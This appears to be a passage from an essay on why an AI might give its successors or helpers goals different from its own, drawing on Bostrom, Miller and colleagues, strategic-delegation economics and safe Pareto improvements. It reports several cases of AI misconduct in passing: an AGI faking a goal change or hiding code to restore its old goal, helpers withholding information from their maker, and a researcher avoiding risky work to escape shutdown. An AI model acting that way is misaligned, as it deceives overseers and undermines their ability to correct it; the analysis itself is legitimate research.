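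Saving storage is a better reason for a maker to simplify its helpers' goals than to simplify its own. If it sends managers to 1,000 mines, storing the mercury clause in all of them would mean making 50,000 fewer paperclips. A manager in a desert might have a one in a million chance of needing the clause, so the expected loss from leaving it out is 0.02 paperclips. The maker can leave the clause out of every desert manager and keep one copy itself, in case a manager reports something odd.

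The ties described in the previous section allow an agent to simplify a goal like this. In a simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent that produces cars avoids any change to its reward function that would make its successor act materially differently, but is indifferent to other changes. A slight saving in memory is enough to make an indifferent agent prefer the simpler function.

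Trimming goals in this way doesn't make values more diverse, because every manager still wants paperclips. If a manager in the Arctic keeps the mercury clause and one in the desert doesn't, their final goals differ, strictly speaking, but the maker has removed the clause only where it expects no effect. The difference would show only if someone moved the desert manager to the Arctic. The storage condition also gives a maker no reason to add an interest that it lacks itself.

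Bostrom also mentions agents that rewrite their goals because their understanding of what exists has changed. They are trying to restate the old goal in terms of the new understanding, so this isn't a reason to want something else either.

### Acting as if the goal had changed

In a footnote, Bostrom considers one more reason to change a goal, which applies to agents that follow evidential decision theory. Such an agent may believe that the universe contains other agents like it and that its own choices are evidence of theirs. If it adopts a goal that is altruistic towards them, it gains evidence that they have adopted a goal that is altruistic towards it.

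A paperclip mind might believe, for instance, that a similar mind in a distant galaxy wants staples. If it came to care a little about staples, it would learn that the distant mind probably cares a little about paperclips. But Bostrom points out that it might get an equivalent result by choosing at each moment to act as if it cared about staples, making some while still wanting only paperclips.

In all four of Bostrom's situations, the agent has to change the goal itself, because acting as if it had changed isn't enough. A seller that can read the paperclip mind's goal won't accept an imitation of honesty, and neither will a captor that can read source code. An agent that wants to be compassionate doesn't satisfy that want just by behaving compassionately. A mind that acts as if it had no mercury clause but still stores the clause saves no memory.

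The paperclip mind in the footnote may have a reason to change its goal after all. It will make staples only while doing so is evidence about the distant mind. If it learns what the distant mind has done, its own choices may give it no further evidence, and it will go back to making only paperclips. It may have a reason to change its goal if it can foresee this and thinks that the distant mind reasons in the same way.

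A mind building a helper can use the test too. Suppose it wants only a map of one branch of mathematics and is considering building a mathematician that loves mathematics in general. It should first ask whether a helper that shared its narrow goal could work as an enthusiast would. A sufficiently able helper would study the neighbouring branches exactly as far as they helped with the map, so the maker needs some further reason to want a real enthusiast.

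### What remains for a mind with one goal

A single-objective optimiser can't be in the third situation, since by definition it has no final goal about its own goals. The two social situations require other agents that can see its goals and have enough power to affect the outcome. Häggström concludes that superintelligent agents would rarely or never change their final goals outside special game-theoretic situations like these.

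Some optimisers may have no other agents to deal with. Bostrom calls an agent a "singleton" if it faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition, and can therefore set policy for the whole world. A singleton could build successors, but if they shared its goal, they would have no reason to distrust it or want it to change. The social situations therefore can't explain why a singleton would build its first successor with a different goal, unless it expects to meet agents it didn't build later on. Bostrom acknowledges that the possibility of other superintelligences complicates an agent's strategy in ways nobody yet fully understands.

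The remaining situation, storage, is the only one of the four open to a solitary paperclip mind, and that mind would gain almost nothing by changing its goal to save space. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is short, even with a few clauses about mercury. Saving storage space is a much better reason to trim a complicated goal, such as one meant to capture everything people care about.

A short goal can still be hard to apply. A mind would have to predict the whole future to work out how an action will affect the number of paperclips that ever exist. Bostrom's condition covers processing a goal as well as storing it. In his exchange with Salamon under *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Byrnes suggested widening the condition to include any "practical considerations about the algorithm actually working well in practice".

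Byrnes thought that this wider category would cover Salamon's mathematicians and most of her list of doubtful assumptions. He put her point about gaining resources by making friends under the social situations. He suggested that agents that care about how they make decisions may never have had a "final goal" in Bostrom's sense, or that Bostrom had overlooked them.

The wider category makes sense, since in each of these cases a mind might work better with a different goal. But it also allows much larger losses. A maker drops the mercury clause because it will almost never matter, whereas a mathematician with a general love of the subject may spend every other week on problems the maker has no use for. If a successor with a complete copy of the maker's goal would have produced 1,000 pages of the map and the mathematician produces 700, the maker must save the equivalent of more than 300 pages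 elsewhere, which is far more than a little saved memory would provide.

A student who keeps putting off a thesis may benefit from learning to love its subject, because willpower runs out. Byrnes doubted that a powerful AI would need such methods as much as people do, since it might edit out whatever was distracting it. If it could write goals into other minds equally well, it could also give every helper an exact copy of its own goal and would not need to supervise them. Byrnes mentioned only the risk of an agent losing control of itself, but his guess would then apply to its helpers too.

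Salamon replied that self-modification can't remove every limit, and gave the example that proofs may stay easier to check than to find. But this limit helps the maker. If proofs are easy to check, the maker can use a mathematician's results without caring what the mathematician wants. It would still lose the weeks that the mathematician spends on irrelevant problems, since checking a proof doesn't show whether anyone needed it.

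She also argued that a mind's own discoveries might disrupt its goals. She even imagined alien minds "encoded in mathematics" that might start running inside an AI as it reasoned.

If a discovery changes a mind's goal by accident, the change does nothing for the old goal. Salamon's argument gives a maker a reason to choose a different goal for its successors only if some other goal is easier to keep stable. Suppose that guarding a narrow interest in one branch of mathematics against every distracting discovery would lose the maker the equivalent of 400 pages of the map, while a general love of mathematics needs no guarding because new discoveries only strengthen it. The maker would then do better to choose the general enthusiast, despite the 300 pages it loses. If guarding the narrow interest lost only 100 pages, the maker should keep its helpers narrow. Salamon didn't estimate the resources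 needed to guard a goal, and said she wasn't sure whether even a powerful AI could spare them.

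## Successors built to be trusted or feared by rivals

Economists call it strategic delegation when someone appoints an agent with different goals because rivals will react to those goals. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that extortionists employ thugs or sadists to collect their money, and that people sometimes make a show of handing authority to a military commander whose motives everyone knows. Someone who makes a threat may have nothing to gain by carrying it out once it has failed, and the victim may guess this, but a sadist would carry it out anyway.

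John Vickers applied the idea to firms in 1985, in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*. Firm B has a market to itself, and firm A is thinking of entering. Suppose B earns 10 alone, 4 if it shares the market and 1 if it fights. A gains by entering only if B doesn't fight. Once A has entered, a manager who wants profit will share the market, earning 4 rather than 1. A foresees this and enters. If B's owner has instead appointed a manager who would rather fight than share, A expects a fight and stays out, so B earns 10 without having to fight.

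The owner corresponds to the maker, and the manager to the successor. The proof that no goal beats the maker's own assumed that the maker's payoff depends only on what the successor does, but B's profit also depends on what A expects the successor to do.

### Two firms that choose their managers' goals

In most markets the manager does have to act on the odd goal, and the owner bears some of the cost. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the total output. Each firm chooses its output, q₁ or q₂, without seeing the other's choice. Firm 1's profit is

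π₁ = (12 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁

and for any given q₂ this is highest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. If both firms maximise profit, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

Now firm 1's owner visibly appoints a manager who values profit plus 3 for every unit sold. (Fanti and Scrimitore (2017) explain in *The endogeneous choice of delegation in a duopoly with outsourcing to the rival* that Vickers gave managers a goal of this form.) For any given rival output, this manager makes 1.5 units more than a profit-maximiser would. Firm 2's manager knows this and cuts back, since extra units would only push the price down further. The outputs settle at 6 and 3, and the profits at 18 and 9. Firm 1's owner still cares only about profit, and has made more of it by appointing a manager with a different goal.

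Firm 2's owner can do the same. If the rival's manager gets a bonus of λ per unit, an owner's best reply is a bonus of (12 − λ)/4 per unit. When both bonuses are 2.4, neither owner can gain by changing their own.

| Managers' goals | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want profit | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Firm 1's manager wants profit plus 3 per unit | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
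| Both want profit plus 2.4 per unit | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

Both owners would prefer to earn 16 each again. But an owner who went back to a profit-maximising manager while the rival kept the bonus would earn only 10.24. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by an action that leaves both worse off if both take it. Giving a successor a different goal can therefore benefit one maker but leave all makers worse off if they all do it.

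Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, proved this for a more general model, in which owners reward managers for a mix of profit and sales revenue before anyone knows exactly what demand or costs will be. They also found that the direction of the change depends on how rivals react. When firms compete by setting prices, an owner wants the rival to charge more, and a manager who visibly dislikes selling cheaply encourages the rival to do so.

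If each firm sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, profit-maximising managers charge 4 and each firm earns 32. Owners who choose their managers' goals strategically will fine them about 0.55 per unit sold, which raises the price to about 4.36 and each firm's profit to about 33.3, at customers' expense. Sklivas (1987) independently found the same contrast, with strategic goals pushing quantity competition towards perfect competition and price competition towards collusion. Fanti and Scrimitore find that the contrast reverses when one firm supplies the other with an essential input.

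A monopolist has no rivals to influence, so it wants its managers to maximise profit. Fershtman and Judd show that owners also return to profit-maximising managers as the number of firms becomes very large, because rivals then hardly react to what any one manager wants. In the example above, the bonus with n firms is 12(n − 1)/(n² + 1), which is 0 for one firm, 2.4 for two, about 1.1 for ten and about 0.1 for a hundred.

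### Why the rival has to see the goal

Firm 2 cuts its output to 3 because it knows what firm 1's manager wants. If firm 2 had only heard a rumour about this, firm 1's owner would spread the rumour and secretly hire a profit-maximiser, who would respond to an output of 3 by making 4.5 units and earning 20.25 instead of 18. Firm 2 can work this out too, so it would ignore the rumour, and both firms would be back at 4 units each.

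Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that contracts rivals can't observe don't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game, where nobody could gain by changing only their own choice. This holds if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between employer and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. When they do, terms that an employer writes only to share risk or to make the agent work can also commit the agent to acting in a certain way towards outsiders.

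If rivals know that the paperclip mind can build only diggers that love digging, they could predict what a digger will do without inspecting it. They would find it harder to trust a maker that can install any goal, because they would suspect it of secretly installing its own.

Another exception arises when rivals can see that an agent has taken over but can't see its instructions. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, illustrate this with a bargaining game. Player 1 can make a low offer, worth 5 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, or a high offer, worth 1 to player 1 and 5 to player 2. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Without agents, player 1 makes the low offer and player 2 accepts, since 1 is better than nothing.

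Player 2 could instead hire a tough delegate, who gets paid only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. Player 1 sees the delegate but not the contract. Player 2 has no reason to pay a delegate to accept low offers, since player 2 could accept them alone, so player 1 should conclude that the delegate is tough and make a high offer. If hiring the delegate costs 1 in total, player 2 ends up with 4 instead of 1. The reasoning fails if player 1 thinks the hiring was a mistake, or if player 2 can secretly rewrite the contract after the game begins.

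A maker's decision to put resources into building a special negotiator can be evidence about what the negotiator wants. That evidence is weak if the maker needed a negotiator anyway, for instance because the bargaining takes place a light year away.

Firm 1's owner has the same problem as the maker that could switch off its honest steel buyer. Once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, the owner would like to dismiss the aggressive manager and earn 20.25. Fershtman and Judd assume that owners rarely change their managers' contracts.

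### AIs that rewrite their own goals

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, apply the same game theory to an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that changes itself. They give three conditions that will probably account for most such changes:

- By its old utility function, the AGI expects to do better if it changes.
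- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can observe its utility function at least in part.

The strong version of the orthogonality thesis is that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment, while the weak version is only that each combination is possible in at least one environment. Miller and colleagues reject the strong version because a more intelligent AGI will understand more game theory and see more reasons to alter its goal. Its goal will therefore depend partly on its intelligence when it has powerful neighbours.

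The new goal could also make the successor harder to bargain with. Suppose two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An AGI that visibly prefers nothing to any share below $80 will probably get $80, though two such AGIs will get nothing. Complete honesty can also be a disadvantage. Imagine an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is weak will destroy it, one who knows it is strong will leave, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. An AGI that can't lie would say if the castle were strong, so its silence reveals a weak one. If the AGI loses 2 in a raid and 10 when the castle is destroyed, an honest AGI loses 5 on average. A known liar loses only 2, because the attacker learns nothing from what it says and always raids.

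In the oddest example, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies, so it makes itself hate green paperclips in a way they can see. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

An AGI would usually do better by faking the change, like the owner who spreads a rumour about the manager. It might also really change its goal but hide a program in its code that later restores the old one. Other agents will look for such programs, and so will the changed AGI, because restoring the old goal would work against its new one. Miller and colleagues point out that an AGI gains less by changing because these precautions use resources and the remaining suspicion makes the change less persuasive.

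Changing a goal more than once can also lead to a terrible outcome. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each comes to care equally about both products. They then meet a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. In two voluntary steps, the paperclip maximiser has reached the worst possible outcome by its original goal. It could have protected itself with a clause forbidding any later change that was a loss by that goal, but the clause would have given its allies a reason to trust it less.

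### Whether competition makes goals more alike

Miller and colleagues expect an AGI far more powerful than anything around it to leave its goal unchanged, but they expect one that faces a few powerful agents to make some changes to its goal.

One prediction concerns extreme competition, in which many AGIs need the same resources to survive, all have the same technology, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and they don't agree to limit the competition. Every day, each AGI meets another at random and plays a game in which the two can cooperate reliably only by showing that their utility functions favour cooperation. Each AGI gives a share p of its utility function to influencing others in this way and keeps 1 − p for everything else it wants. Since a higher p brings more resources, each AGI has to raise its p above the others', and p approaches 1. The survivors may end up with nearly the same utility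 function.

This looks like the opposite of what Fershtman and Judd found, since the owners in their model go back to giving managers the original goal as more firms enter the market. The results differ because the rivals can see and use different information. A firm in a crowded market responds to the price, which no single manager affects much, while an AGI that meets one partner at a time responds to that partner's goal, however many others there are.

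The prediction counts against value diversity. Rivalry gives makers a reason to build successors unlike themselves, but makers who all face the same rivals have a reason to build the same successor. In the worked example, both owners chose a bonus of 2.4. Alliances have a similar effect. The paperclip and thumbtack maximisers began with different goals and ended with identical mixtures of the two.

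Miller and colleagues call convergence "merely a possibility". The best goal near a black hole may not be the best one in the space between galaxies. If similar goals made it easier for the AGIs to cooperate, they might agree to limit the competition, which would ease the pressure. The best goal may also depend on what everyone else wants. Suppose an aggressive AGI gets 5 points when it meets a passive one, which gets 1. Two passive AGIs get 3 each, and two aggressive ones fight and lose 1 each. The population then settles at half of each type. Goals do vary in this case, but competition supports only as many types as there are niches for, and none of them need resemble what the makers first wanted.

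The old goals would probably keep some influence. An AGI that began with the goal of making paperclips would likely have allowed itself only changes that led to more paperclips, so it would still give them some weight.

### Goals that make conflict harmless

Successors with uncompromising goals are most dangerous when both sides build them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of the same resource. If each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before either learns of the other's commitment.

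Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, use altered goals for the opposite purpose. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. They call it safe if this holds however the players' representatives would have played, so the players don't need to predict who would have won.

Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each will send a representative, who can bring an army or not, and can demand the desert or not. An army is always worth having, because a country with one can invade a country without one. So by default both representatives will bring armies, and if both demand the desert, there will be a war.

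The countries can agree to send their representatives without armies and to make the representatives dislike a clash of unarmed demands exactly as much as a war. In each cell below, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| Choices | Result with armies | Real result without armies | What the unarmed representatives care about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
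| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. A representative who would have backed down with an army will back down now. The only difference for the countries is that a double demand gives each of them 1 instead of −3. If each representative makes a demand a quarter of the time, they will clash one time in 16, and each country gains 4/16 = 0.25 on average. Even without knowing how often clashes would happen, the countries can see that neither will be worse off.

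These representatives have goals that their makers don't share, since they dread something harmless. Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other's. Otherwise Aliceland could promise to disarm, send an army anyway and gain 5 while Bobbesia lost 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a game in which only one side needs to change its representative's goal.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a related idea, the surrogate goal. An agent designs its successor to care about something new slightly more than about the agent's own goal, so that others will threaten the new thing instead. The paperclip mind might build a negotiator that cares intensely about a heap of blue pebbles. An extortionist would then threaten the pebbles, and if bargaining failed, no paperclips would be lost. The negotiator must concede exactly as much as its maker would have, because conceding more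 would invite threats and conceding less would make conflict more likely.

Rivals also have to accept the arrangement. They may fear that a maker with only pebbles at risk will demand more, so the researchers think a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before any other bargaining commitment. Two agents might even insist on different improvements, which would give them a new source of conflict.

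Later work has reduced the need for altered goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) argue in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that showing what a representative really wants takes a great deal of insight into how it makes decisions. They prefer promises that anyone can check afterwards. In a token game, for example, the players agree what they will really do for each combination of moves, then write their moves on paper. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) have computer programs renegotiate inefficient outcomes, again without changing what anyone wants.

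Players in a token game still have their own goals, so a clash on paper must still hurt them, or they would make demands more freely. Altered goals avoid this limitation. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which a token game reduces each player's loss from a clash from 9 to 2, whereas Aliceland and Bobbesia made their clash harmless by altering goals. But in the paper's tests on 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes, token games with payments between the players produced improvements more often than altered goals did, and larger ones on average. When there were several improvements to choose from, altered goals did tend to leave the players with less to argue about.

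### Whether a rule would do instead

A maker can often commit itself without giving its successor a new goal. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that binds the sender. Firm 1's owner could earn the same 18 by visibly ordering the manager to make 6 units whatever happens.

Fershtman and Judd answer that an owner who doesn't know what demand will be wants a manager who can respond to it. Suppose the 12 in the price formula is only an average, and the true number is equally likely to be 6 or 18. Only the managers will find out which. If firm 2 has a profit-maximising manager, firm 1 earns:

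| What firm 1's owner commits to | Weak market (6) | Strong market (18) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 36 | 20 |
| An order to make 6 units | 0 | 36 | 18 |
| A manager who values profit plus 3 per unit | 4 | 40 | 22 |
| A rule to make half the true number | 4.5 | 40.5 | 22.5 |

The new goal is much better than the rigid order, which is worse than no commitment. But the flexible rule is even better, and a manager who follows it can still want only profit. A maker needs the new goal only when it can't write a good enough rule, perhaps because it can't list the situations its successor will meet.

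AIs that can read each other's source code should find rules easier to use. For a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 2 if both defect and 3 if both cooperate, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the instruction "cooperate if the other side's instruction is the same as this one, and otherwise defect". If both sides use it, each gets 3, and neither gains by switching to another instruction. A rival that can read code well enough to find a successor's final goal could presumably find an instruction like this too. The successor could then do as Bostrom suggested and act as if its goal had changed without changing it, and rivals could believe it would keep doing so because its code enforces the behaviour.

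Giving a successor a new goal still has one advantage over binding it with a rule. A successor that wants only paperclips will look for loopholes in any rule that reduces the number it can make. If it must pay for steel, for example, it might pay and then steal the money back. A successor that values honest dealing has no reason to look for such loopholes. If rivals can verify a goal more easily than they can check a rule for loopholes, they may insist on the goal. Nobody knows which would be easier in a mind much more complicated than a contract, and the case for using new goals as a form of commitment depends largely on the answer.

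A singleton has no reason to build successors that rivals would trust or fear unless it expects to meet rivals later. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI which came to dominate the solar system could consider what distant peers would infer about its goals when deciding how to treat life on Earth. But those peers would be judging its conduct, and it could behave well while still wanting only paperclips.

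## Supervision costs and workers with interests of their own

Even a mind with no rivals has to check whether its helpers are doing what it wants, and correct them when they are not. The resources it uses to do this are its supervision cost. Salamon's mathematics example, in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, depends on this cost. A mind that wants only to map one branch of mathematics, B, will need results from other branches too, because a question in one branch can often be answered only with tools from another. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, is about whole numbers, but Andrew Wiles proved it with elliptic curves and modular forms. In Salamon's solution, the mind creates researchers who love mathematics in general and does not fully supervise them.

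Close supervision could use a lot of resources. To judge whether a week on knot theory was well spent, a supervisor may have to understand knot theory almost as well as the researcher does.

Researchers who wanted only the map of B, however, wouldn't need supervisors. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) note in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that when a human worker and an employer share an objective, the employer gets the best possible result without incentive pay.

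### Three ways to staff the project

Suppose the mind has a fixed budget of computing power, which would produce 1,000 pages of the map if all of it went into useful work on B. The mind can choose among three workforces:

- **Exact copies** want only the map of B. The mind uses up a share a of its budget installing this goal and verifying that it has done so, and the rest goes into the map. The output is 1 − a.
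- **Supervised generalists** work on B as long as someone checks them. Supervision uses up a share m of the budget, so the output is 1 − m.
- **Unsupervised enthusiasts** love mathematics in general. A share f of their work helps with B, and their interest makes them k times as productive as the others. The output is k × f.

Enthusiasts beat supervised generalists when kf > 1 − m, and they beat exact copies when kf > 1 − a.

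Suppose supervision uses up half the budget, 40 per cent of what enthusiasts do is useful for B, and enthusiasts are one and a half times as productive as generalists. The enthusiasts then produce 1.5 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 600 useful pages, and the supervised generalists produce 500. But if installing and verifying the exact goal uses up only a tenth of the budget, the copies produce 900. Enthusiasts produce more than copies only if that share of the budget, a, is more than 0.4.

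Even if supervision takes a lot of resources, the mind would create workers with other goals only if copying its own goal also takes a lot of resources, or if workers' own interests make them much more productive.

Even this comparison flatters the enthusiasts, because it treats a love of mathematics as free to install. If installing and verifying it uses up a share s of the budget, enthusiasts beat copies only when

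(1 − s) × kf > 1 − a

If the two goals are equally hard to install, s and a cancel out and kf has to be more than 1. With f at 0.4, enthusiasts would have to be more than 2.5 times as productive as copies. Salamon's example therefore requires a maker that finds "wants the map of B" harder to install than "loves mathematics", since a general difficulty in giving goals to minds would hurt both designs.

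### How hard is it to copy a goal?

There is some reason to think that a narrow goal would be harder to get right. A researcher who turns out a little fonder of algebra than the maker intended will still send back theorems, and f might fall from 0.4 to 0.38. A researcher who almost wants the map of B could do much worse. It might want the map to have as many pages as possible and pad it, or want to be the one who finishes it and hide results from its colleagues. To rule out every near miss of this kind, the maker may need a lot of tests. (An enthusiast can also do worse than waste time, for instance by taking the maker's resources for its own research, but that is a risk with any successor that wants something else.)

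On the other hand, a maker that builds software has to design and verify a researcher only once. Suppose that this takes as many resources as running 4,000 researchers. If the mind has enough resources to run 5,000 in all, a is 0.8, and the enthusiasts are easily the better choice. If it has enough to run 100,000, a is 0.04. The share of resources spent on supervision doesn't shrink as the project grows, because each new researcher produces more work to check. A large project should therefore favour exact copies. This is a problem for the argument, because large projects are also where supervision is most burdensome.

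The calculation changes if copies don't stay the same, for example if two copies of the paperclip mind come to disagree about what a paperclip is. If the maker has to verify every copy again each year, then a, like m, includes a term that grows with the workforce. Nobody has measured this for the kind of minds Salamon was considering, but if Byrnes is right in guessing that powerful AIs will be good at modifying themselves, a could be low.

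Human employers have to hire people who already have goals of their own, so we can learn something about m, k and f from economics, but very little about a.

### What supervision does to the work

The share m counts only the resources that supervisors use. Supervision can also make the work worse, because a supervisor can reward only what it can measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover. Some teachers cheated. In 1989, for example, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography classes the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

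In the model, a worker divides limited attention between tasks. Unusually for economics at the time, the worker enjoys working up to a point and needs a reward only to go beyond it. Imagine a researcher who is happy to work ten hours a day. It can prove theorems, which its supervisor can count, or think about which theorems would be worth having, which its supervisor can't see. Suppose the value of a day's work is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other. With no bonus, the researcher doesn't mind how it divides its time, so it agrees to spend five hours on each task, and the day is worth 25. If the supervisor pays even a small bonus per theorem, the researcher gives up money for every hour it spends thinking, so it only proves theorems. It may now work fourteen hours a day, but the day is worth nothing because none of those hours are spent thinking.

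Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best whenever an essential task can't be measured and competes for a worker's attention with one that can. If the tasks can be separated, they recommend giving the measurable ones to one worker and the rest to another. A maker could then reward its proof-checkers for each proof they check and give its explorers no performance reward.

Any helper with limited attention that works for a reward, human or not, will move its attention to whatever earns the reward. But this result doesn't support building workers that love a particular subject. The researcher in the example likes work and doesn't mind which work it does, so it does what its employer asks without pay. A maker that could build such a worker wouldn't need to give it a love of mathematics.

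Another of their results supports the same conclusion. The harder it is to measure someone's main work, the more strictly an employer should limit their private projects. An employer can let a salesperson on commission run errands during the day, because running too many would reduce their commission, but a bureaucrat on a fixed wage has no such reason to get back to work. By this reasoning, a mind that can't measure contributions to B should keep its researchers away from knots rather than make them fond of knots.

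Their work does suggest a use for a more modest interest. A worker on piece rates may neglect the machines, since oiling them earns nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom use a similar idea to explain why a fast-food franchisee kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant usually got no incentive pay. The franchisee owns the restaurant's future value and so has a reason not to damage it to raise this month's sales. Strong rewards for sales would be dangerous for the company-owned restaurant because its manager has no such stake in its future.

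A paperclip mind could do something similar by building a miner that cares about the condition of its drill as an end in itself, and then rewarding it for ore. The miner would have a small intrinsic interest, but one that wanted paperclips would look after the drill anyway.

### Interference and initiative

A worker who will do anything still needs someone to decide what it should do, and in mathematics, deciding may be most of the job. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies a case in which nobody knows at first which projects are good, and somebody has to find out.

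In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate and a superior can each investigate the possible projects. If the superior finds out what they are worth, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his favourite, and she accepts it because she doesn't know enough to choose a better one. He then has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, although she still has the formal right to decide.

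The subordinate's effort e, which is also his chance of success, satisfies

(1 − E) × b = marginal cost of e

where E is the chance that the superior finds out for herself and b is what he gains from getting his own favourite. The more she investigates, the less he does, because she makes his discoveries useless whenever she succeeds.

Suppose a maker's favourite project would add 100 pages to the map, and its helper's favourite would add 60 on average. The helper values getting its favourite at 0.8, and an effort of e costs it e²/2, so it chooses e = 0.8 × (1 − E). If the maker stays out of it, the helper's effort is 0.8, and the maker can expect 0.8 × 60 = 48 pages. If the maker investigates with a one in four chance of success, the helper's effort falls to 0.6, and the maker can expect

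0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 0.6 × 60 = 52 pages

If the helper had kept trying as hard as before, the total would have been 61 pages. If investigating uses up the equivalent of 8 pages, a maker that ignored the helper's reaction would expect to end up with 53 by interfering. It would actually end up with 44, compared with 48 if it left the helper alone, so it should not interfere.

Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misbehaviour, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes. In those cases, more checking makes people behave better. A maker could sensibly check every night that no researcher has stolen electricity, but never ask why one of them is reading about knots.

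The maker could compromise between checking everything and checking nothing by letting helpers start whatever they like and stepping in only when the loss is large. If stopping a project halfway wastes 20 pages, it is worth stopping one to gain 50 pages but not to gain 10. Because the helpers know this, they keep some of their initiative. A superior with too many subordinates to interfere much with any of them gets a similar result without meaning to. Aghion and Tirole find that the best organisations are, in a sense, always overloaded.

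Supervised helpers may also keep secrets, because telling the maker something useful makes it more likely that the maker will learn enough to overrule them. Suppose a helper gets half as much satisfaction from the maker's favourite project as from its own, and has a 60 per cent chance of identifying its own favourite. It does better to keep the maker ignorant. If the helper had the final say, it would lose nothing by sharing what it knew, because the maker could only offer it more ideas.

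These effects can arise without hurt feelings, as long as the helper wants something different from its maker and has a better use for its effort than making discoveries its maker will override. A helper that shared the maker's goal would also investigate less if the maker was investigating, but only to avoid duplicating work. Aghion and Tirole therefore give a maker a good reason to leave enthusiasts alone once it has them, but no reason to prefer them to copies.

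But they describe a reason to create a third kind of mind. An owner sometimes hands difficult decisions to a manager whose goals lie between the owner's and the workers'. The workers lose less when this manager overrules them than when the owner does, so they show more initiative. The owner also keeps more control than if the workers decided for themselves. A mind that already employed enthusiasts might appoint supervisors who cared partly about B and partly about mathematics.

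### How people respond to being watched

Control can also backfire because people resent it. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in 2006 with a game. One player had 120 points and could give any number of them to a second player, who received double. Beforehand, the second player could either leave the choice open or insist on a minimum. With a minimum of 10, the average gift was about 17.5 points, compared with about 23 when the choice was free. The minimum stopped anyone from giving less than 10, but many people who would have given more cut their gifts. Most of those who did so said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

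Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner later repeated the experiment with several new groups of students. They again found hidden costs of control, but these were usually smaller than what the controlling player gained. Other researchers suspect that the way an employer imposes control also matters. So the effect is uncertain even among people, and a maker of minds could avoid it altogether, because it has no reason to build a researcher that takes offence at being controlled.

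Better evidence about research comes from science funding. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two kinds of grant given to biologists and medical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, tolerates early failure. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, have short review cycles, targets set in advance and little tolerance for failure. According to MIT News, the study tracked 73 scientists whom HHMI began to support between 1993 and 1995, and followed their work until 2006.

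HHMI picks people who are already successful, so simply comparing them with other scientists would show little about the effect of its funding. Azoulay and his co-authors gave more weight to government-funded scientists whose earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI group, and compared how each group's work changed over time. The HHMI scientists went on to produce high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into new lines of research.

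The method can't rule out that HHMI is good at spotting people who are about to do their best work. The two kinds of grant also differ in several ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from lighter supervision.

Part of the explanation would apply to minds that aren't human. A researcher might have to choose between a safe project worth 10 pages and a risky one with a one-in-five chance of being worth 100, or 20 on average. But if the researcher's maker shuts down any researcher whose project fails, and the researcher wants to keep doing mathematics, it will choose the safe project, whether or not it feels anxious. A researcher that wanted only the map would care much less about being shut down if an equally good researcher took its place.

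Both groups of scientists presumably loved their subjects, though, so the study compares closely supervised enthusiasts with loosely supervised ones. It is more relevant to how to manage enthusiasts than to whether to create them.

### Does interest make a worker better?

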